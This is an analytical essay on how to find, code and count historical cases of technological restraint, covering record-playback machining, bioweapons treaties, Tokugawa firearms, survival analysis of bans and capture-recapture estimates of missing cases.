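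Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, writes that evidence of rejected alternatives does not always survive, but that historians can usually find it if they look. His example is the wooden military aircraft of the 1930s. Aviation historians had almost completely ignored them, although engineers discussed them openly in technical journals and several countries built wooden aircraft during the Second World War, including the successful British Mosquito.

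Schatzberg's experience may not be typical, though. A historian usually starts looking for an alternative after finding some trace of it, so alternatives that left no trace never get counted as failed searches. Both of his main examples, wooden aircraft and Noble's machine tools, were also developed into working machines. An idea rejected after a single meeting would be much harder to find.

### Why record-playback was not restraint

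Noble's case is a good example of a forgotten technology. General Electric decided to stop, but none of the explanations for its decision has much to do with preventing harm to others, so the case is a poor example of restraint.

Noble's preferred explanation is that managers wanted control of the shop floor. The project began soon after machinists led the largest strike in General Electric's history. With record-playback, a machinist still chose the speeds and the number of cuts, so the company would have kept depending on the machinist's skill. Numerical control let managers move those choices to an office. Earl Troup, who had worked on both systems, told Noble that numerical control put the machine in the hands of management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

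There were many other reasons for choosing numerical control over record-playback. The Air Force wanted machines that could cut complicated aircraft parts along four or five axes at once, which neither record-playback nor a person working by hand could do. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the Air Force also agreed to pay for more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. With record-playback, any error in the recording carried over to the copies, and potential customers thought the system, with about 200 electronic tubes, was too complicated for a workshop.

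The people involved disagreed about what had mattered most. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, recalled that nobody had wanted the system. His boss, Harry Palmer, thought the marketing department could have done better. General Electric had tried to sell it only to companies that built machine tools, and Palmer believed the factories using those tools would have wanted it if they had known about it.

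Noble says he emphasised control partly because other accounts usually leave it out. That is a reasonable choice for a historian, but it means the space he gives each cause shouldn't be taken as a measure of its importance. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that Merritt Roe Smith, an admiring reviewer, criticised the book for neglecting economic explanations in favour of social and political ones. Smith also thought the subject was so new that there was no comparable scholarship to judge the book by. A count of recovered cases would often have this problem, since each case might depend on one historian's interpretation.

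Readers also questioned Noble's account of numerical control, the technology that won out over record-playback. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner and Fallows both disputed that numerical control necessarily makes workers less skilled. Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that large aerospace firms had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines and that numerical control was mainly a tool for small shops. This suggests that the effects Noble found in big factories were not typical, but it doesn't show why General Electric dropped record-playback in the 1940s.

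The case is easy to code even though its history is disputed, because the motive is "other" whether General Electric cared most about control, money or accuracy. The company also didn't give up the capability, because its customers got automatic machine tools anyway. Record-playback didn't disappear either. It remained the usual way to program industrial robots until around the time Noble wrote, and a 1968 study found six record-playback machines in use in Britain.

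The same history shows how easily one case can be counted several times. Lloyd Sponaugle applied for an American patent on a similar idea in 1944, and Leif Eric de Neergaard did so in 1945. Eric Leaver demonstrated a nearly identical system in Canada in 1947. A list of forgotten inventors would include all three alongside General Electric, Gisholt and Thomas, although they were all pursuing much the same technology.

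Rejecting a technology can make it look worse in retrospect, as with nuclear reactors. Noble explains that all the later investment goes into the chosen technology, so comparing a modern computer-controlled machine with a 1947 prototype is weak evidence of which technology had more promise in 1947.

This recovery was also slow. Noble conceived the book in the mid-1970s and published it in 1984. Nobody can spend that long on each of several hundred technologies, so a researcher would do better to draw a small random sample from a larger list and study it thoroughly.

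### What people remember

People have an impression of how common restraint is before they search any archive. That impression depends partly on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973). The heuristic often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when examples are memorable for some other reason.

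In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, while others heard lists with the sexes reversed or with different kinds of celebrity. Of the 99 people who then compared the number of men and women, 80 wrongly judged that the sex with the famous names was the larger group. They had heard every name, but the famous ones were easier to recall.

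If Maas is right that people remember failed arms control better than unbuilt weapons, the heuristic will lead them to underestimate restraint. This would be fairly easy to test on nuclear weapons, because the true figure is roughly known. A researcher could ask people what share of the countries that explored or pursued a bomb never built one, and compare their answers with the 68 to 74 percent calculated earlier. If most people guessed 20 percent, Maas would be right, at least about nuclear weapons.

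Restraint can also look more common than it is because a few successes are famous. The best example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It is on Grace's list of slowed technologies. Frickel et al. and Kempner et al. both use it as their example of scientists regulating themselves, and both cite the same 1979 book on the limits of scientific inquiry. Someone who read all three might overestimate the evidence for scientific self-restraint, because they all describe the same episode.

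Asilomar is also a weaker case than its reputation suggests. Paul Berg and other biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments in July 1974. At the conference the following February, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safety precautions, and that only the most dangerous experiments should wait. By 1982 an American company was selling human insulin made with recombinant DNA.

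Recording "recombinant DNA" as a forgone technology is a mistake, because scientists delayed it only briefly and then used it on an enormous scale. A narrower entry for the experiments they continued to defer might be defensible, but it would have to meet the ten-year rule on its own, and the American restrictions became much looser within a few years.

Anyone compiling cases can guard against both problems by tracing each entry back to its earliest source and counting episodes rather than mentions.

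### Restraint that was secretly broken

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. When the treaty came into force in 1975, anyone counting cases could reasonably have recorded that both superpowers had given up a whole class of weapon.

The Soviet government was actually expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist from the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what he knew. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

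In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues then settled the source of the anthrax. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military facility. Animals had died further along the same line. This pattern fitted a leak into the air rather than contaminated meat.

How much this changes a count depends on what counts as a case. If each country's decision is a separate case, the Soviet Union moves from restraint to pursuit, and the American decision of 1969 still counts as restraint. If biological weapons are a single technology that counts as forgone only when every capable country holds back, they no longer count as forgone. A record that listed them as forgone would have been wrong for nearly two decades before the evidence came out.

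A promise to hold back is weaker evidence than dismantling that inspectors have checked. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system of its own, so nobody could routinely check whether the Soviet Union was complying. By contrast, when South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, international inspectors visited the sites and examined the records. A coder should mark cases like South Africa's as verified and cases that rest only on a promise as claimed.

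Secrecy can also cause the opposite mistake, which is to count a country as a builder after it has stopped. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after insisting that it still had chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading governments sent to look for them, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Anyone who coded Iraq as a builder in 2003 would therefore have been wrong, although Iraq is a poor example of voluntary restraint because it acted under heavy international pressure.

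### Did Japan give up the gun?

Tokugawa Japan is one of the most popular examples of a society rejecting a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In the popular version, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, then banned guns and the samurai went back to swords.

The lists disagree on how long this lasted. Kelly writes in *The Technium* that Japan outlawed the gun "for a century", while Maas's essay gives 250 years. Much of the story's popularity comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, who taught English literature and wanted to show that people can choose to reverse a technology. Even Perrin described control over gunmakers tightening gradually, rather than a single ban.

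Historians of Japan now mostly reject the idea that the country gave up guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep wild boar and deer away from their crops. The authorities licensed and registered guns and sometimes confiscated them. The shogunate and regional lords also kept guns for their own forces.

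Part of the story is true. Japanese gunmakers made little progress in military firearms for about two centuries, while European armies kept improving theirs. But Japan saw hardly any fighting after the government put down a rebellion in 1638, so it had much less reason to pay for better guns. A state that controls who has guns in order to preserve a long peace has not given them up. The case should come off a strict list of forgone technologies, or appear on a looser one as a restriction on ownership.

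### The bathtub ban

Kelly's list of technologies that societies have prohibited also includes bathtubs. The best-known story about banning them comes from a joke by the journalist H. L. Mencken, who published a fake history of the American bathtub, "A Neglected Anniversary", in the *New York Evening Mail* on 28 December 1917. He wrote that a Cincinnati merchant had installed the first one in 1842, doctors had denounced bathtubs as dangerous, Virginia had taxed them, and Boston had made bathing illegal except on medical advice.

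Mencken had made it all up. He was surprised to see newspapers and reference works repeat it as fact, and he confessed in 1926, but people went on repeating it for decades.

Kelly gives no source for his entry, but he probably relied on Mencken, because no well-known real ban on bathtubs fits. Even if the story were true, Mencken's ban applied only in Boston, so it would barely meet Kelly's definition, which excludes small localities.

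If Maas is right, English investors avoided sawmills because they believed in a law that didn't exist, so their mistake had real effects at the time. Mencken's bathtub ban, however, could not have stopped anyone from buying a bathtub in the 1840s, because he invented it about seventy years later.

Kelly's post names 13 banned technologies, and two of the bans, on guns and bathtubs, look exaggerated or false. This does not show that 15 percent of his full list of about 40 is unreliable, because the 13 are not a random sample and the gun and bathtub stories are suspicious partly because they are so memorable. The other entries need the same check. For a ban, a researcher should find the text of the law or decree, or a historian who has read it, and then look for evidence that people at the time knew about it. An entry that fails this check should stay out of the main count until somebody finds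 better evidence.

### Where to search

As with the denominator, the best sources are those that somebody compiled before the outcome was known, or for a purpose unrelated to restraint.

The files of organisations that decide what to fund are a good place to start, because minutes and internal reviews may record the reasons people gave for a decision at the time. Noble's experience shows that researchers should also look outside the organisation, because participants keep papers that their employers throw away, and should interview participants while they are still alive.

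Interviews have their own bias. In *Research Interviews in Historical Practice*, a historian of human genetics recalls that some people flatly refused to discuss parts of their work, because things that once seemed acceptable no longer do. By contrast, people may overreport restraint. An engineer whose project ran out of money might prefer to remember that the team had worried about its dangers, so a flattering motive needs support from a document written at the time.

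For military technology, a researcher could compare a defence ministry's published budgets from one year to the next and note every programme that disappears. Removing those that finished, merged or changed their names would leave a list of cancellations that nobody selected for being interesting, and the same budgets would show which programmes survived. Secret programmes may never appear. The reason a programme ended will rarely be in the budget, so the list would only identify which files to read next.

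Researchers could use patent secrecy orders to find inventions that never reached the public. More than 5,000 American orders have been in force at a time in recent years, and researchers can't examine those inventions, but older orders are more promising. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Daniel Gross (2019) studied about 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The government lifted most of these orders in 1945, so a researcher could take a random sample and find out which inventions anyone used.

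Secrecy orders are valuable because they identify technologies that officials took seriously and that ordinary histories would probably miss. However, an order alone is not evidence of restraint, since the government may have hidden an invention because the armed forces were using it.

Rejected grant applications are closer to the decision, since reviewers have to give reasons. But funding agencies usually keep them confidential, so a researcher would need the agency's cooperation to study them. Rejected applications also exclude anyone who was too discouraged to apply. Slides by Joanna Kempner for the Consortium of Social Science Associations, COSSA (2015), list subjects, including abortion, emergency contraception and adolescent sexual health, on which researchers had stopped submitting applications after political controversy. Some researchers had left the country or left academia.

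To detect this kind of discouragement, a researcher could count all applications on a subject, successful or not, before and after a public controversy. One suitable period is the 2000s, when Republicans in Congress made cutting "unworthy" health research grants part of their platform. Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* describes how researchers reacted. If applications on the targeted subjects fell while those on similar subjects held steady, that would be some evidence that researchers had chosen not to propose work.

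Researchers should keep a log of every search, including those that find nothing, and record which sources mention each case. They can later use the overlap between independent searches to help estimate how many cases all of them missed.

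## Allow for restraint that ended and restraint still in force

Whether a technology counts as forgone depends on the date of the count. In 2012, nobody had started building a new nuclear reactor in the United States for more than thirty years. Work began in 2013 on two that are now running, so a researcher counting in 2012 would have coded the country differently from one counting in 2014.

Whatever date a researcher picks, some restraints will have ended by then and others will still be in force. Here are four hypothetical bans, as they would look to someone counting in 2006.

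| Ban | Began | Ends | What the researcher knows in 2006 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 1900 | 1930 | It lasted 30 years |
| B | 1950 | 2040 | It has lasted at least 56 years |
| C | 1990 | 1996 | It lasted 6 years |
| D | 1990 | 2090 | It has lasted at least 16 years |

Bans B and D are censored, meaning the researcher sees only part of their duration because they haven't ended. If the researcher counts only finished bans, the data are truncated, meaning some durations are missing altogether because of their length. The four bans last 56.5 years on average, but the two finished ones averaged 18.

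Truncation is a worse problem than censoring. The entry "at least 56 years" for ban B is true and useful, but a list of finished bans omits ban B, so a reader can't tell that it exists.

### Why recent bans look short on Kelly's chart

In a post in The Technium, Kevin Kelly plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and concluded that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. The post has no date, but the chart's file name, 200602011748, looks like a timestamp, so he probably made the chart on 1 February 2006.

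Kelly says the chart "includes only prohibitions that have concluded". A ban that began in 1990 could therefore appear only if it had lasted 16 years or less, while one that began in 1506 could have lasted up to 500 years. This limit is enough to produce a downward trend in duration even if newer bans last as long as older ones.

To see this, suppose that every ban in history has the same constant chance of ending each year, and that bans last 100 years on average. Take the bans that began T years before the chart. A share p = e^(−T/100) of them are still in force. Because the chance of ending never changes, those will last another 100 years on average, for a total of T + 100. If m is the average length of the ones that have ended, then:

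100 = (1 − p) × m + p × (T + 100)

Solving for m gives:

m = 100 − T / (e^(T/100) − 1)

| Ban began | Years before the chart (T) | Share that had ended by 2006 | Average length of those that had ended |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1506 | 500 | 99% | 97 years |
| 1806 | 200 | 86% | 69 years |
| 1906 | 100 | 63% | 42 years |
| 1956 | 50 | 39% | 23 years |
| 1990 | 16 | 15% | 8 years |

The average falls from 97 years to 8, although bans in this example are as durable in 1990 as in 1506. The 1990 figure is also nearly useless for predicting how long recent bans will last. It would be about 8 years whether the true average were 50 years or 1,000, because endings are spread almost evenly over such a short window and their average is close to half its length.

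A second kind of truncation probably affects the early end of the chart, because a three-year ban in 1450 is much less likely to have left a record than one that lasted three centuries. If Kelly missed short early bans as well as long recent ones, both gaps would bias the trend toward bans getting shorter over time.

Bans may still have become shorter. Kelly reasonably expects this because products now go out of use faster, and a ban on an obsolete product soon stops mattering. But his chart would look much the same whether he was right or wrong.

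A fairer test would include bans still in force and follow every ban for the same length of time. A researcher could take all bans that began at least 20 years before the count, calculate the share that ended within 20 years, and compare that share across centuries. In the invented example, the share is 18 percent in every century, so a rise in the real share over time would support Kelly.

His reason is also a reason to record how each ban ended. A ban on crossbows hasn't failed if nobody wants them any more because armies have switched to guns.

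### Using the cases that haven't ended

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods for estimating durations when some are incomplete. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which includes each unfinished case for as long as researchers observed it.

The calculation starts by sorting the cases by duration. Each time a restraint ends, it takes the cases still under observation just before that point, finds the share that survived it, and multiplies that share by the result from the previous ending. An unfinished case never counts as an ending, but it counts among the survivors until its last known date.

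The table applies this to six restraints. The start dates for the restraints on Italian nuclear power and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer) come from a list by AI Impacts, which marks both as continuing "to present". AI Impacts last edited the list in October 2023, so the table counts those two cases only up to 2023, although both restraints may well have lasted longer.

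| Years | Restraint | What happened | Under observation | Share surviving this point | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Ended | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 27 | Human cloning, from 1997 | In force in 2024 | 5 | – | 83% |
| 30 | American bar on strep A vaccine trials, 1970s–2000s | Ended | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 35 | No new American reactors, 1978–2013 | Ended | 3 | 2/3 | 42% |
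| 36 | Italian nuclear power, from 1987 | In force in 2023 | 2 | – | 42% |
| 38 | CFCs, from 1985 | In force in 2023 | 1 | – | 42% |

By this estimate, 42 percent of restraints last longer than 35 years. Counting only the three finished cases would give an average of 22 years, with none longer than 35.

A cruder method gives a similar result. Across the six cases, restraint ended three times in a combined 167 years of observation, or about 1.8 percent a year. If that rate were constant, restraint would last 56 years on average.

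These figures are too unreliable to quote as findings, because the six cases were chosen for convenience and a standard 95 percent confidence interval around the 42 percent runs from about 6 to 77 percent. They also depend on small decisions about dates. In his AI Impacts post on regulation, Jeffrey Heninger measures the American reactor gap from 1978 to 2023, and admits in a footnote that this isn't quite fair, because he counts from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. With his dates, the restraint lasts 45 years, longer than any other in the table, so the estimated share still in force drops from 63 percent to zero when it ends.

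The ten-year minimum in the coding rule proposed earlier is also a form of truncation. It excludes the recombinant DNA pause, which raises the share of restraints lasting longer than 35 years from 42 to 50 percent. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to restraints that have already lasted ten years.

The method also assumes that the cases people stop observing are no more likely to end than the ones they keep observing. This could easily be false for a list that volunteers update when they happen to notice something. If they tend to stop checking once a taboo is weakening, the list will make restraint look more durable than it is. The remedy is to go back and check every case on the same date, which is tedious.

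### Restraints that are weakening or new

Several well-known cases look different in late 2026 from how they looked when people compiled the lists.

**American nuclear power.** World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit in September 2026 for a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. It will be the country's first small modular reactor. The review took 14 months, according to the NRC (2026). In November the commission approved a four-reactor plant at Long Mott in Texas. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) adds that this was the year's third permit for an advanced reactor and the first time the agency had approved a pebble-bed core.

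The Texas permit, however, allows construction but not operation, which needs a separate licence. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Dow, the chemical company whose site the plant would supply with steam, says it has not made a final decision to build. So a coder who asks whether anyone has started building a reactor should date the end of the restraint to 2013, while one who asks whether the United States builds reactors at close to its earlier pace should record the restraint as weakening and check again in a few years.

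**Solar geoengineering.** It isn't clear when this restraint began. AI Impacts gives both 1974, when somebody proposed the idea, and 2006, when the scientific taboo on discussing it broke. Public opposition was still stopping experiments in 2024. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, Harvard researchers that year abandoned a project, started in 2015, to release chalk particles from a high-altitude balloon. In May 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a cloud-brightening experiment that it had learned about from the *New York Times*.

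Since then, public and private money has moved into the field. The British research funder ARIA is spending £56.8 million on a programme that includes five outdoor experiments. According to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*, the first began in Canada in January 2026 and pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. Another will carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere inside a container and bring all of it back.

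Stardust Solutions, a private company, has gone further commercially. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that it has raised $75 million since 2023, hopes to make billions by cooling the planet, and disclosed in May 2026 that its reflective particles are made of silica. Sources disagree about whether it has tested anything outdoors. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* says it appears to have done so, but Stardust's chief executive told Undark, in an article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also carried, that it had done only "a few outdoor aerial checks".

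Open discussion has also become easier. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). No international rule has replaced the taboo. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither.

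Whether the restraint has ended depends on which activity the coder chose. Nobody has tried to cool the planet on a meaningful scale, so restraint from that is still in force. Kushnir (2026) wrote in December, in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, that the world hasn't decided whether to do it. But if the restraint was against releasing any reflective material, it ended by 2022, when the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico. ARIA's ice experiment doesn't count in either case, because the definition used here covers only particles in the upper atmosphere.

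**Heritable human genome editing** means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants could inherit. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He served three years in jail and has returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025). Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that his is still the only publicly known case to have led to births.

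Governments responded by tightening the rules. China amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited or cloned human embryos (BioEdge, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*). Japan passed a similar ban in July 2026, with up to ten years in prison, but still allows basic research (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

Companies are pushing against the restraint on embryo editing. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie has since started another, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances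 require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called for a temporary moratorium after a Columbia University laboratory reported progress in editing human embryos.

A coder who requires everyone to hold back would say that this restraint ended in 2018. That follows the rule but leaves out that restraint became stronger after somebody broke it. It would be better to record the breach and then start a new spell for each country that passed a law. Japan's legal ban is less than six months old, so it provides almost no evidence yet about how long such bans last.

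After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep, many people thought a human would be next. The media scholar Dave Karpf reviewed the predictions that *Wired* published between 1997 and 2002. On its February 2001 cover, the magazine predicted that somebody would clone a human within twelve months, and the president of a cloning company told *Wired* he had no doubt that people were already doing it. Human cloning still hadn't happened when Karpf wrote in 2024.

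In the table above, the observation period for cloning therefore ends in 2024, after 27 years. Barnett and colleagues discount the case because it covers only one generation, which amounts to saying that it is censored. They are right that 27 years of restraint can't show that cloning will never happen, but it is evidence against the prediction that restraint would collapse within five years.

In Karpf's explanation, cloning is only partly a case of restraint. He emphasises that governments withheld money, and that a whole research team would have had to risk their careers by deceiving their university. But he also points out that the science was hard, since Dolly took 277 attempts, and that biomedical research moved on to other techniques.

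**Mirror-image bacteria.** Natural proteins and DNA each have a characteristic handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala and colleagues warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and argued that nobody should create them unless strong new evidence showed they were safe. They thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away.

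The call not to build mirror bacteria may turn out to be a remarkable case of scientists forgoing a technology in advance, but it does not yet belong in a table of durations. Restraint should be counted only from the point when a laboratory could build a mirror bacterium. Counting from 2024 would credit the scientists with years of restraint in which they gave up very little. The call could still have an effect before then if funders and laboratories decline to support or carry out the earlier steps, and each of those refusals could be a case of its own.

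Some restraint lasts only weeks. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI has forgone GPT-6.1 itself and may never release it, but if we count any model of roughly that ability, the company only delayed release by about a month. The second way of counting seems more useful for asking whether a company can hold back under competition, though a month may have been all OpenAI needed to fix the problem.

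### When a delay counts as success

Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks this evidence is useful for judging whether a 100-year pause is possible, but says there is much less evidence about a 1,000-year pause.

The 50-year figure mostly reflects when the restraints began. AI Impacts dates the restraint on vaccine challenge trials to 1974, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Heninger wrote in 2023, so a restraint that began in 1974 could have lasted at most 49 years by then. For restraints still in force, "about 50 years" is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't show that restraint tends to give way at around that age. His list does include one delay that ended. He estimates that the Ming dynasty's decision to stop its treasure fleets in the early 1400s delayed colonialism by about 50 years.

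How far we can extrapolate from 50 years of restraint depends on whether restraint becomes more or less likely to end as it ages. If the yearly chance of ending stayed at the 1.8 percent estimated from the six cases, a restraint that had already lasted 50 years would have about a 41 percent chance of lasting another 50, and practically no chance of lasting 1,000. Heninger thinks an institution survives when each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping. If so, the yearly chance of ending might fall as a taboo becomes part of how people grow up, or rise as the people who remember the original danger die. Six cases are too few to show which happens.

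Kelly counts postponement as a point against bans, but he also mentions that the Amish find delay useful enough and that others hope a better replacement will turn up in the meantime. Some advocates of restraint want a postponement. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues against heritable editing for at least the next ten years, because there is no medical need for it, nobody has shown that it is safe, and the ethical questions remain open.

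How long a restraint must last to count as a success depends on its purpose, so the simplest solution is to choose that length before looking at the outcomes, then estimate the share of restraints still in force at that point. In the six-case table, the estimate is 83 percent at ten years and 42 percent at just over 35, and the table has no estimate for a century. Someone who values every year of delay could instead use the average time in force within a fixed period, which for the same six cases is about 28 of the first 35 years.

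A restraint can last longer than the delay it causes, though. Suppose governments ban a technology from 2030 to 2050, but nobody could have built it before 2045 anyway. The twenty-year ban delayed the technology by at most five years.

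## Estimate how many cases are missing

Even a thorough search will miss some cases. Researchers can estimate how many by comparing lists that different people compiled. They can also use inventions that several people made independently to estimate how many inventions nobody made. Both methods give only a rough idea of scale, and the second doesn't measure restraint itself.

### Estimating a total from two lists

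Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists of its members. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch 50 fish, and 10 have marks. The second catch included a tenth of the marked fish, so it probably included about a tenth of all the fish. If so, the lake has about 500 fish.

If one list has n1 cases, the other has n2, and m cases are on both, then:

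total ≈ n1 × n2 / m

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Researchers often use it for populations that are hard to count directly. *Population size estimation based upon ratios of recapture probabilities* (2011) mentions gaps in disease registries, illegal behaviour, and undetected cases of the sheep disease scrapie in Great Britain. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* applies the two-list version to suicides in Cambodia and heroin use in Thailand.

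Nobody seems to have applied it to technological restraint, so the next example is only an illustration.

### Matching AI Impacts with Maas

The AI Impacts page on technologies not pursued has 17 entries. One of them, "various weapons", covers four kinds (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and land mines), so counting each kind separately gives 20. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay has 19 cases if his four missile-defence projects count as one. These 19 are the 15 coded earlier, plus Japanese guns, delays to India's nuclear weapons programme, the nuclear programmes that other states abandoned, and limits on biological weapons programmes.

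The table shows every pair that a coder might plausibly treat as the same case.

| AI Impacts entry | Maas's entry | Same case? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, in some countries | Abandoned national nuclear weapons programmes | Yes |
| Excalibur | Space-based missile defence, including Excalibur | Yes |
| Biological weapons, in some countries | Slowed or limited biological weapons programmes | Yes? |
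| AI winters | Early neural networks | No? |
| Geoengineering | Vietnam-era weather control | No? |

The biological weapons match is doubtful because a country can slow a programme without giving it up. The long neglect of neural networks could count as part of an AI winter, but Maas blames it on computer hardware that suited other methods. Geoengineering and weather control both involve putting particles into the atmosphere, though for very different purposes.

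With the first three matches, the estimated total is 20 × 19 / 3, or about 127. The two lists have 36 different cases between them, so about 91 would be missing. The next table shows how the estimate changes if a coder accepts fewer or more matches.

| Matches accepted | Number of matches | Different cases found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear weapons and missile defence | 2 | 37 | 190 | 153 |
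| Also biological weapons | 3 | 36 | 127 | 91 |
| Also AI winters | 4 | 35 | 95 | 60 |
| Also geoengineering | 5 | 34 | 76 | 42 |

Changing a single judgement about biological weapons raises the estimated total from 127 to 190. The estimate also depends on what counts as one case. If "various weapons" stays as one entry and Maas's nuclear and biological programmes are combined to correspond to it, the lists have 17 and 18 entries with two matches, and the estimated total is 153.

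Statisticians usually prefer a variant called the Chapman estimator when the overlap is small:

total ≈ (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With three matches, this gives an estimate of 104 cases. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 178. The lower end is impossible because the lists already contain 36 cases.

Maas's longer survey provides a rough test, since it lists about 160 candidates, more than the estimated total of 127 or 104 cases. Some would probably not qualify on closer study, but the comparison suggests that either the estimate is too low or the survey covers a wider range of cases than the two short lists do.

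### Why the overlap misleads

People who compile lists read each other's work, and when two lists draw on the same sources, they overlap too much and the estimated total comes out too low. Grace is a co-founder of AI Impacts, and most of the ten entries on her list are also on its page. If eight of them are, the formula gives a total of 17 × 10 / 8, or about 21. The two lists already have 19 different cases, so only two would be left to find. That estimate is clearly wrong, because Maas's short essay has 16 cases that aren't on the AI Impacts page.

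Lists built on different definitions have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose there are 100 cases in all. One compiler's definition covers 60 of them and the other's covers a different 60, with 20 in common. Each compiler independently finds a third of the cases that fit their own definition, which is 20. Each of the 20 shared cases has a one in nine chance of being on both lists, so the expected overlap is about 2.2 and the estimate is 20 × 20 / 2.2, or about 180, instead of the true 100.

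This probably affects the Maas and AI Impacts lists, since Maas's sawmills and hovertrains don't fit AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation. Applying one definition to both lists before comparing them could fix this, but it would leave very few cases. The five strict filters used earlier cut fifteen of Maas's cases to two, and only one of those, missile defence, has a match on the AI Impacts page. If a coder then decides that Excalibur, the missile defence project, was abandoned for some other reason, no matches remain and the formula divides by zero.

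False entries also inflate the estimate, since a mistaken case is likely to be on only one list. Maas's list includes guns, which Japan didn't really give up, and the flying shuttle, which nobody decided against. Without those two, the estimate falls from 127 to 113.

Some cases are also much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 200 cases, 40 famous and 160 obscure, and two people search independently. Each finds half of the famous cases but only 5 percent of the obscure ones, so each list has 20 famous cases and 8 obscure ones. On average they share 10 famous cases and 0.4 obscure ones. The estimate is 28 × 28 / 10.4, or about 75, well under half the true number. It is too low because both people tend to find the same famous cases, even if neither makes a mistake.

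These errors can all affect the same pair of lists. AI Impacts looked for candidates partly by searching related writing, so its researchers may well have read Maas's essay. If they did, the estimate would be too low. The different definitions would make it too high. Nobody can tell from the lists alone which error is larger.

### A lower bound from several lists

With more lists, a researcher can at least allow for the fact that some cases are harder to find. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived a minimum for the total:

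total ≥ S + f1² / (2 × f2)

S is the number of different cases found, f1 is the number on exactly one list, and f2 is the number on exactly two. If every case were equally easy to find and had only a small chance of being on any one list, the second term would on average equal the number missed. When some cases are harder to find than others, they are more likely to be missing from every list, so the number missed is higher than the second term.

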